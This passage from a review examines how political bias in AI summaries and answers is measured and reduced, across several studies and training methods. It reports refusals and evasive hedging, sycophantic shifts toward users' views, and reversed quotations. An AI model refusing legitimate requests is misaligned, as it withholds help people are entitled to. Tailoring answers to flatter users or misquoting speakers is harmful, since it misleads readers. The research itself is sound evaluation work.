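Suppose the classifier can pick out the Democratic summaries 80% of the time and the Republican ones 84% of the time. The index is then −4 points, and the minus sign means that the neutral summaries read more like the Democratic ones. These were the actual values:

| Issue | Average index | Most extreme index |
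|---|---|---|
| Gun control and gun rights | −3.63 | −9.49 |
| Healthcare | −3.09 | −6.14 |
| Abortion | −2.79 | −4.30 |
| Immigration | −2.57 | −5.66 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.05 | −2.98 |

In one example, an article reported hoax calls about shootings at New Mexico schools. The neutral summary stated that the incidents "highlight the urgent need for gun control", much like the Democratic version.

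The averages all lean the same way, but the index is calculated without comparing summaries with their articles. If the articles on guns leaned left, faithful summaries of them would also resemble the Democratic versions. Vijay and colleagues drew on a range of outlets to avoid this, though a balanced list of outlets doesn't guarantee balanced coverage of every issue. The index also depends on how the model writes the partisan versions. If it caricatures Republican views, a classifier will easily identify the Republican summaries, and the index will be negative even if the neutral summaries are fair.

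Newer models seem to do the opposite. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles in left-leaning, right-leaning, centrist and faithful versions. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, centre or right. It labelled 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's left-leaning summaries as left, but only 61% of its right-leaning summaries as right. For Grok 4, which did best, the figures were 95% and 83%. No open model scored above 17% on right-leaning summaries. Gemini labelled most of the misses "centre", so these models write right-leaning summaries with only a weak slant. Such summaries are hard to tell from neutral ones, which would push the polarization index up. The index could therefore change sign from one generation of models to the next even if the neutral summaries stayed the same.

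The faithful versions are the most relevant to ordinary summarising. For the five commercial models, the summary's label matched the article's in only 41% to 44% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Even when Gemini 3 Pro labelled full articles, its agreement with the reference labels was equivalent to about 47% accuracy, so most of the mismatches may come from the judge or the labels rather than from summaries drifting towards the centre.

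A left, centre or right label also describes only crudely how a summary changes a story. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) measured framing, which is how a text presents information, regardless of its accuracy. Several of the 27 systems it tested had higher framing rates than human-written summaries. When the points in a debate are known, calculating coverage separately for each side tests lean more directly than any of these measures, because it compares the summary with the source and shows which points were left out.

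### Quotations that reverse the speaker

Errors can also favour one side. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) counted a particularly serious kind. They gave seven models ten short statements on a topic, each from an invented person. Between one and nine of the statements leaned left, and the rest leaned right. The models had to write a news article that quoted these people without distorting what they meant. The models produced 10,850 articles across 31 topics.

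Every model reversed the speaker's stance in 33% to 38% of its quotations. In the assisted dying debate, this would be like quoting the opponent who raised A1 as a supporter of the bill. To find out whether such errors amount to a lean, an evaluator needs two figures:

reversal rate = reversed quotations ÷ all quotations

direction = reversals from right to left ÷ all reversals

A direction of 0.5 means that the errors affect both sides equally. GPT-4o misquoted people about as often as the other models did, but its direction was 0.52, so its errors had hardly any political pattern. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had a direction of 0.67, so about two out of three reversals turned a right-leaning speaker into a left-leaning one. Only DeepSeek shows a clear lean in this comparison, but neither model would be safe to use for summarising a debate.

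Yoo and Shin had first asked each model to choose between pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. GPT-4o picked the left-leaning statement 98% of the time, yet 47% of its articles leaned right. This result suggests that questionnaires, a popular way to measure a model's politics, poorly predict how it handles other people's opinions.

When the ten statements were evenly split, only 11% of the articles were neutral on average. This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the prompt told the model to act as a journalist who could take any position and had no obligation to be neutral. Yoo and Shin show that the models differed in how they responded to this prompt, but not how they would respond if asked for a neutral article. The reversed quotations are harder to excuse, since the prompt expressly forbade distortion. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026,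 and newer ones may reverse quotations less often.

### Paired prompts

When a prompt includes no source text, an evaluator has nothing to check the answer against, but can compare the answers to a pair of prompts. The two prompts make the same request from opposite political sides, and the evaluator looks for differences in how well the model responds. For assisted dying, one prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of legalisation and the other for one against it. Both essays should be one-sided, so the evaluator ignores that and compares how well they are argued.

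Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-known version. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes, analysis of evidence and direct questions about the model's opinion. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives each pair three scores:

- Even-handedness is whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
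- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with counterarguments or caveats.
- Refusals are answers in which the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal, but they differ more in how often they acknowledge opposing views and refuse requests. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 also refused 5% of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Because so many models now score close to 100%, the test is more useful for identifying poor performers than for ranking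 good ones.

Anthropic tested its own models against an ideal it had trained them to meet, and used one of those models as the grader. It also ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' standing instructions but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, which may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. However, Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, and two competitors scored higher than Claude.

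Anthropic also repeated part of the grading with other models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the main grader on even-handedness in 94% of pairs, and GPT-5 agreed in 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic correctly concludes that models are more consistent than people, but consistent graders can share a mistake. It does not report how often the model graders agreed with the human ones, which would be more useful.

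The graders' disagreements show how much the results depend on the definition. Anthropic reports in the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude graded such pairs as failures because that answer had not done what the user asked. People who have read vague summaries of disputes will probably agree with Claude.

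A model can treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate, so accuracy needs a separate test. Two essays on assisted dying could each contain an invented statistic and still receive full marks for equal treatment if they argued equally well. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

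Paired prompts can test whether a model panders to its user or whether it favours a side, depending on the pair. To test for pandering, one user says that they support the bill, another says that they oppose it, and both ask for a summary of the debate. A model that gives Summary 2 to both users passes, because it has treated them identically. To test whether the model favours a side, the evaluator asks for a summary of the supporters' case and a summary of the opponents' case. The same omissions then produce coverage of 4 ÷ 4 and 1 ÷ 3, so the model fails.

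### Scoring each answer against a standard

OpenAI's method doesn't compare answers with each other. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and in emotionally charged liberal and conservative versions. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 then grades each answer for five faults:

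- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 (perfectly objective) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

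This method can catch one-sided coverage that paired prompts miss. If a model covers only the liberal side of an issue no matter who asks, its answers to paired prompts will match, but the grader can still mark each one down. But the grader needs a standard of objectivity, and OpenAI uses its own, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was assessing its own products, and it published no results for competitors.

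OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is easy to misread because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were about politics, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political responses were biased. OpenAI doesn't say what share of responses are about politics.

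### Short answers in the Washington Post test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave arguments from the left, from the right or from both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the social network Gab promotes as conservative, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

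These results are consistent with a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, described in Harrison (2025), in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. But the size of the effect in the *Post*'s test is due in large part to its instructions, which limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test on two of the models. Its author removed the instructions step by step, and then also removed questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. A question stayed in only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. These are the shares of answers with only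 left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | similar | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

One instruction was not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue for one side, but the differences that suggested this were within the margin of error.

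Evaluators should test summaries at the length that readers will see. When there is room for only one argument, the model has to choose which one to keep, and in the *Post*'s 30-word test most of the models usually chose the left's. A model that covers both sides in a full page might still do the same in a one-sentence summary. One criticism of the test is that hardly any real user asks for a political answer in 30 words. That is fair if the test is meant to measure ordinary conversation, but people do ask for very short summaries, and the published sentences on The Flip Side are about that length or shorter.

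A commenter on the post pointed out that a model could always give both sides' arguments and still choose the left-wing policy every time. The author therefore had two newer models score the answers again under stricter criteria, using the version with no instructions and no fringe questions. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 73% of its answers, and in 21% it did not present right-leaning arguments in any substance. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a preference for the left in 30% of its answers but gave right-leaning arguments real consideration in all of them. The rerun found far fewer one-sided answers than the *Post* did, but it still found a moderate lean to the left, especially in GPT-5.5.

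### Six models before the Swedish election

A much larger test produced a different picture. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied six models shortly before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 97 propositions from the online questionnaires that Swedish voters use to find their closest party, such as "an aviation tax should be introduced", and added ten of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to tweets, which they adapted from *IssueBench*, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), a collection based on real requests from users. Each prompt came in a neutral, a positive and a negative version:

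107 propositions × 77 tasks × 3 versions × 6 models = 148,302 texts

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. People had not finished checking a sample of these labels when the study appeared, so the exact figures are provisional. The table counts the propositions on which at least half of a model's texts fell into one category when the prompt was neutral:

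| Model | Only or mostly for | Neutral | Only or mostly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7 | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 |

The column of zeros in the table shows that no model mostly opposed any of the propositions, even though they came from all parts of the political spectrum and included both raising and lowering taxes. The models apparently tend to support whatever the prompt proposes. The wording may have encouraged this, since the study's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

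The scores on individual propositions point the same way. Bruinsma and colleagues convert the labels to numbers from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con" and average them. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely for the idea, 1 mostly for it, 25 neutral ones, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against:

(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

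The other five models averaged +0.83. They also averaged +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a proposal from the opposite political direction, so they backed both. Grok scored +1.92 on repeal. It was the only model with a consistent position on the two propositions, and that position was conservative. It was also more supportive than the others of deporting foreigners for minor offences, banning burqas in public and requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants.

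A bias towards proposals can look like a political lean if most of the proposals come from one side. Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries of European Parliament debates may be an example, since they tilted towards the provisions under discussion. An evaluator can tell the two biases apart by reversing the motion and keeping the arguments the same. For the assisted dying debate, one version has a motion to legalise the practice and the other has a motion to keep the ban. If the summariser drops the opponents' points, A2 and A3, in both versions, it is biased against opponents of assisted dying. If it drops the opponents' points in the first version and the supporters' points in the second, it is biased towards whichever side proposes the motion.

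Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The coding could also distort the comparison, because the parties' positions are coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A neutral answer is therefore at a distance of 1 from a party that agrees or disagrees, and 2 from a party that does so completely. A model that was always neutral would seem closest to the party that gave the fewest strong answers, whatever that party stood for. This matters most for GPT, which was neutral on 77 of the propositions.

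Bruinsma says in the Chalmers University of Technology press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. An average near zero can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out, so it doesn't show whether the one text a reader sees is balanced. The models could write for either side when asked, following 83% to 93% of the instructions to support a proposition and 97% to 99% of those to oppose one.

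### When ChatGPT remembers the user

None of these tests included a user's past conversations, which ChatGPT can draw on when its memory is on. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied their effect in the last days before the American midterm elections (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Two language models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told whether memory had been on.

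ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers first measured how much the ratings differed between two answers without memory. They then compared an answer with memory to one without. The second difference was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The judges found a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the sources and tone hardly changed, so the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

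The comparison shows that a test on a blank account can miss part of what users see, though the effect is small, the figures are preliminary, and ChatGPT's overall leaning, left or right, remains unknown from this test. Cho and colleagues had warned that models might tailor legal summaries to a role inferred from earlier conversations, and this is some evidence that ChatGPT does so with politics. Someone who wants a neutral summary of the assisted dying debate is better off turning memory off first.

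### Why the tests disagree

An OpenAI model was the most one-sided of six models in the *Post*'s test and the most neutral of six in the Swedish test. Anthropic rated Grok 4 as nearly perfectly even-handed, while Grok 4.3 leaned left in the *Post*'s test and right on several issues in the Swedish one. The model versions differ, but the tests also measured different things.

| Test | What the model had to do | Country | What counted as balanced |
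|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answer matching requests from opposite sides | Mainly the US | Equally good help for both sides |
| OpenAI | Answer questions with five different slants | Mainly the US | Few faults against OpenAI's own standard |
| *Washington Post* | Answer political questions in 30 words | US | Arguments from both left and right |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write essays, posts and briefs on propositions | Sweden | Texts neither for nor against the proposition |
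| Center for Information Technology Policy | Answer election questions in users' own accounts | US | Ratings that don't move when memory is on |

Answer length probably explains much of the difference for OpenAI's models. The Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for both sides, and GPT-5.5 gave one-sided answers far less often without the 30-word limit.

Country matters because "left" and "right" mean different things in different places. Support for publicly funded healthcare puts a model on the left in the United States but says much less about it in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the American two-party system found all its models closer to the Democrats. Results can differ even between neighbouring countries. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots were in the centre or left of it on a Danish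 election questionnaire, and that all tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote. ChatGPT, by contrast, almost never named anyone in the Princeton audit.

Web search adds another source of variation because the answer then depends partly on which pages the system finds, so OpenAI left search out of its evaluation. If a chatbot with search leans to one side, the cause could be the model, the search engine or what journalists have written, and testers can't tell which from the finished answer alone.

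The definitions of balance can also conflict. A persuasive essay with no counterarguments does well in Anthropic's test if the model's essay for the opposing side is just as good, but it counts as one-sided in the Swedish test. A model can't do well on every measure, so a claim that one is "unbiased" means little without the name of the test. For summaries, the *Post*'s approach and coverage by side are closest to what readers need, since both measure whose arguments the text includes.

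### False balance

Most of these tests reward a model for treating the two sides alike, which is not always right. The Decoder argues that some right-leaning positions in the *Post*'s test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a chatbot that supplied a conservative answer would be treating facts or basic rights as debatable. The LessWrong post similarly points to ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and argues that a model reporting this evidence has not taken a side just because one party has changed its position.

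The objection is sound for questions of fact. For example, the evidence that human activity is warming the climate is overwhelming. An answer that gave equal space to the opposing view would make readers think that scientists were evenly divided. A paired test could reward such an answer, because a model that argued equally well for both views would get full marks for even-handedness.

In the debate over assisted dying, no study can settle whether a dying person's freedom to choose matters more than the risk that others will feel pressure to die. An appeal to human rights can't settle it either, because both sides could make one. People who agree on every fact can still disagree, so a model that presents only one answer has taken a side.

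The objection could also let testers excuse almost any lean, including one they share, by declaring the other side wrong. Testers should use evidence to decide which questions are settled, and do so before they see any answers. The 30% rule in the LessWrong post is a reasonable way to find live disputes about values, but it would not work for facts, because far more than 30% of a party's voters can believe something false.

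Most political questions mix facts and values. Whether to tax aviation, for example, depends partly on how much the tax would reduce emissions, which is a factual question, and partly on how much inconvenience people should accept for the sake of the climate, which is a question of values. A good answer reports the evidence on emissions as it stands and gives both sides of the argument about inconvenience.

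A summary of a particular debate still has to report what the speakers said. If research showed that six-month prognoses were almost always right, the summary should still include A3 and attribute it to the opponents. The research findings could go in a note outside the summary.

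## Prompting and training models to summarise fairly

The measures that detect unfair summaries can also help produce fairer ones. A developer can state the aims in the prompt, ask the model to revise its own work, use a measure to pick the best of several drafts, or train the model on the scores. The effort ranges from a few extra words in a prompt to days of computing.

### Instructions and extra reasoning

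Chatbot makers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation. In Claude's system prompt, Anthropic asks the model to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones, to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user requests it. Anthropic also wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test. The company reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. It gives no scores for the same model with and without the prompt, so the size of the effect is unclear.

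Narrow instructions have worked better than broad ones. Asking models to preserve the degree of certainty removed most of their bias towards greater certainty, while asking GPT-5 to give all speakers equal attention made its summaries of parliamentary debates worse.

Another simple option is to have the model reason before it writes. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared a plain request for a summary with eight strategies, using GPT-4.1. Some strategies had the model plan the summary, extract important sentences or answer questions about the text first. Others had it revise a draft or write several and choose one. The study also tested o1, o3 and GPT-5, which reason internally before answering. The texts were 100 documents from each of eight collections, which included news, scientific papers and novels but no political debates.

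Most of the strategies made summaries more like human-written ones but less faithful, according to AlignScore. Across the twelve set-ups, resemblance and faithfulness were correlated at −0.69. The plain request did well on both. GPT-5 was the most faithful, and human raters agreed, giving it 4.42 for faithfulness, compared with 3.98 for the strategy of extracting sentences first. A model judge gave all five systems in that comparison between 4.96 and 4.99, so relying on its scores would have hidden the difference.

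Longer reasoning did not help either. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort, its AlignScore fell on all three collections they tried. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no consistent pattern. On scientific papers, its AlignScore rose from 0.88 with no reasoning to 0.98 with a moderate amount, then fell to 0.75 with a large amount. Its SummaC score, however, was highest with the large amount.

In one of their examples, a guide to cutting vegetables recommends pieces two to three inches long for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. The strategy that summarised the guide in parts and then combined the summaries applied the cooking length to everything. The caveat "in a small minority of cases" could disappear from F2 in the same way.

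### Choosing the best of nine drafts

Ri and colleagues tested several methods on political text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the left-leaning and right-leaning passages on an issue and had it summarise one side in a sentence. Besides a plain prompt, they tried five methods:

- Self-Refine: the model criticises and revises its own summary three times.
- Debate: three copies of the model read one another's summaries and update their own over three rounds.
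- PINE: a change to the model's internal attention gives the chosen side's passages more weight, wherever they appear in the input.
- Reranking: the model writes nine summaries, another model scores each for coverage and faithfulness, and the highest-scoring one wins.
- Preference tuning: the scores from reranking become training data.

Reranking makes use of the variation between drafts. If a model includes both A2 and A3 in only one draft in five, the chance that at least one of nine independent drafts includes both is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The scorer still has to pick the good draft. Ri and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as the scorer. In their test with known answers, it had picked the summary with better coverage about 75% of the time, but the more faithful one only 52% of the time.

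Preference tuning needs pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. People usually do the marking, but Ri and colleagues used the scorer instead. The model wrote several summaries of an input, Qwen scored them, and the researchers paired a higher-scoring summary, marked as better, with a lower-scoring one. They repeated this cycle for ten rounds, so later summaries came from a model that had already improved. They trained on 1,716 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning documents and kept another 100 pairs for testing. Training took two to three days on four high-end graphics processors.

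The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model's probabilities with those of the model before training:

loss = −log σ(β × (log(new ÷ old probability of the better summary) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse summary)))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and Ri and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, the new and old probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better summary and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626. The formula ignores how much higher the preferred summary scored, so a pair with close scores counts as much as a pair with a wide gap. Any mistakes the scorer makes also carry over into training.

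Four political science undergraduates then marked the key points in documents and summaries, and recorded which ones matched. They produced 75 annotations for each method. These are the average numbers of key points per document:

| Method | Included | Left out | In the summary but not matched to the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Self-Refine | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
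| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| PINE | 1.21 | 3.24 | 0.71 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Preference tuning | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Average coverage was 0.347 with the plain prompt, 0.410 with reranking and 0.437 with preference tuning. Faithfulness was 0.642, 0.673 and 0.724, respectively. Self-Refine and debate improved coverage slightly but left faithfulness about the same, and PINE improved neither.

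Even the best method left out 2.5 key points per document on average and included only 1.7. More than a quarter of the points in its summaries matched nothing the annotators had marked in the document. The one-sentence limit explains only some of the omissions. The tuned model's summaries averaged 43 words, and Summary 2 fits five short points into 59.

The evidence for an improvement over the plain prompt is fairly convincing for preference tuning and less so for reranking. If we treat the annotations as independent, the tuned model's gain of 0.38 included points is about 2.6 times its standard error, while reranking's gain of 0.21 is only 1.4 times. The two methods ranked in the same order on automatic scores for all 200 test inputs. The judge model that produced these scores was different from the one used for training but had the same instructions. The improvement in faithfulness didn't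 come from copying the source, since about 95% of the four-word sequences in the tuned model's summaries did not occur there, compared with 93% for the plain prompt.

Extra rounds of revision or debate raised automatic coverage scores but not faithfulness, even with nine copies of the model debating or eighteen rounds of revision. Debate seems to have introduced an error in one example about student loans. Summaries from four other methods said the political right called President Biden's relief plan a "Band-Aid", but the summary produced after debate said the right called it "a reasonable measure". The tuned model's summary claims that the plan "unfairly excludes the truly rich", while Self-Refine's counts the exclusion of the rich in the plan's favour, so at least one of those two must be wrong.

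Yuan and Zhang's results are less favourable to reranking. In one of their eight strategies, GPT-4.1 wrote several drafts and a judge chose among them, but the resulting AlignScores were middling at best. Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than GPT-4.1, so its drafts may have varied more in quality, which would make choosing among them more useful. A developer using a current model therefore has reason to test reranking before paying for nine summaries instead of one.

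### Training a model to treat both sides alike

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic uses this method in what it calls character training, rewarding Claude for answers close to a written list of traits. These traits include answering so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints.

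Traits like these can conflict with giving each side's best case. An answer that nobody can place politically may just be vague. Another trait is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", which a good persuasive essay might do. Anthropic calls the process experimental and doesn't report what the traits changed, so we can't tell how much this training contributed to Claude's high scores for even-handedness on paired prompts.

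*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* compares a model before and after training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for each of two goals, balanced rhetoric and substantive help with whatever the user asks. A judge checks the rhetoric against a list of 38 manipulation techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. Even the order of two clauses can slant a sentence. For example, "his speech was received well, but it included controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than the same facts in reverse order.

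Each goal defeats itself if it is the only one. A model rewarded just for balance learns to hedge and refuse, since evasive answers to both sides look alike. A model rewarded just for helpfulness adopts the slant of every prompt. On prompts meant to teach balance, the researchers therefore multiplied two scores:

reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

Under this rule, an evasive answer earns little even if it is perfectly balanced. These are the results on new prompts, according to GPT-5.5, a different judge from the one used in training:

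| Model | Balanced rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The improvement is large, and the small trained model did better than every leading model in the comparison. But the helpfulness figure is an average over single answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that gave one side all the help it wanted and the other side only half would score the same as one that gave each side three-quarters.

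The definition of balance also depends on the judge. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one, and answers midway between them scored highest. If Gemini's left-leaning answer is moderate and its right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint will be to the right of where most people would put it.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) make such choices easier to see in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, into 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them. The liberal and conservative arguments are separate items, so a judge can distinguish an answer that develops both arguments from one that develops neither. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

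Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and trained three models on the highest-scoring answers. All three moved to the right, even on political topics left out of the training. Across different settings, two of the models covered at least the full range of political lean found among existing models. A developer can therefore correct or introduce a lean equally easily by changing the two weights.

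Separate weights can also expose an unintended incentive. Gaebler and colleagues first had each model rank answers using the constitution as a guide, then estimated the weights from those rankings. Gemma's rankings produced a positive weight on sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. A single overall score would have made this hard to notice. The researchers replaced that weight with a penalty, and the trained models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

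### Rewarding endorsement and a range of views

The best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, rewarded statements that participants were likely to agree with. Researchers at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. The system collected each participant's written opinion on a political question and drafted statements for the whole group. A reward model, trained on people's rankings of earlier statements, predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used these predictions to select one. Participants then criticised the statement and the system revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups often moved closer to agreement.

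Endorsement by everyone is a good test of common ground but a poor test of a summary of a dispute. All twenty speakers in the assisted dying debate might endorse "dying people deserve good care, and any change in the law needs safeguards", even though that sentence contains none of the seven key points. A safer reward for summaries would be based on whether supporters approve of the account of their own case and opponents approve of the account of theirs. Even then, people may approve of an argument that is better than the one their side made.

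Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for covering many views. Their aim is Overton pluralism, which means answering a contested question with the range of views that a society considers defensible. For each question they have a list of reference perspectives, which a model wrote and people reviewed. The main parts of the reward are:

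coverage = reference perspectives that the answer matches ÷ all reference perspectives

uniqueness = distinct perspectives in the answer ÷ all perspectives in the answer

Answers in the right format get a small bonus. The matching program pairs each reference perspective with at most one perspective in the answer, so a model can't get credit twice by rewording the same view. After training, a three-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 on an entailment-based measure of coverage, compared with 27.2 when the researchers only prompted it for several perspectives.

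The reward doesn't penalise perspectives that match no reference view. If one answer lists the five reference views and another adds five distinct invented views to them, both have a coverage of 1 and a uniqueness of 1. In a summary, the invented views would also be misattributions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can appear more pluralistic by adding unsupported views, and recommends measuring validity alongside coverage.

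### Learning from reconstructed arguments

A model might also become a better summariser by learning how arguments work. Ryu and colleagues ran their system for restating arguments on 3,175 texts, more than half of them written by language models, and used the results as training data.

The researchers trained two base versions of Qwen3 on these examples, then on each of seven tasks, including judging argument quality, finding an unstated premise and legal reasoning. They compared the results with training on the task alone:

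| Task | 4B model, task only | 4B model, reconstructions first | 8B model, task only | 8B model, reconstructions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the unstated premise | 86.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Legal argument | 47.2 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| Logical reasoning | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| Judging persuasiveness on r/ChangeMyView | 53.8 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |

Scores rose on all seven tasks for both models. Training on older, mostly simpler collections of reconstructed arguments, or on free-form analyses of the same texts, gave less consistent gains. Results were mixed for models that could already follow instructions and got no further training on the tasks. One improved from 22 to 34 at judging argument quality, while another fell from 65 to 62 on legal argument.

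None of the seven tasks is summarising, so the benefit for summaries is only a reasonable guess. Ryu and colleagues also left fallacious arguments out of the training because including them lowered scores on the other tasks, whose arguments are mostly sound. Real debates contain many weak arguments, and a summariser has to report F3 without repairing it. A model trained only on sound arguments might learn to replace a speaker's poor reason with a good one.

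### An illustrative reward

The following reward for summaries of a debate is an illustration, not a published method, and nobody has trained a model on it:

reward = lower of the two sides' coverage − 0.5 × share of statements that are unsupported − 0.25 × share of caveats lost

The last term counts only the caveats and other qualifications on points that the summary includes. Summary 1 covers every point, adds nothing and keeps all six qualifications. Summary 2 covers all the supporters' points but one of the opponents' three, and loses one of three qualifications:

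Summary 1 = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

Summary 2 = 0.33 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.25

With the average of the two coverage scores instead of the lower one, Summary 2 would get 0.58. The average has a worse fault, which appears when space is short. Suppose a summary has room for four points:

| Supporters' points kept | Opponents' points kept | Average coverage | Lower coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
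| 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
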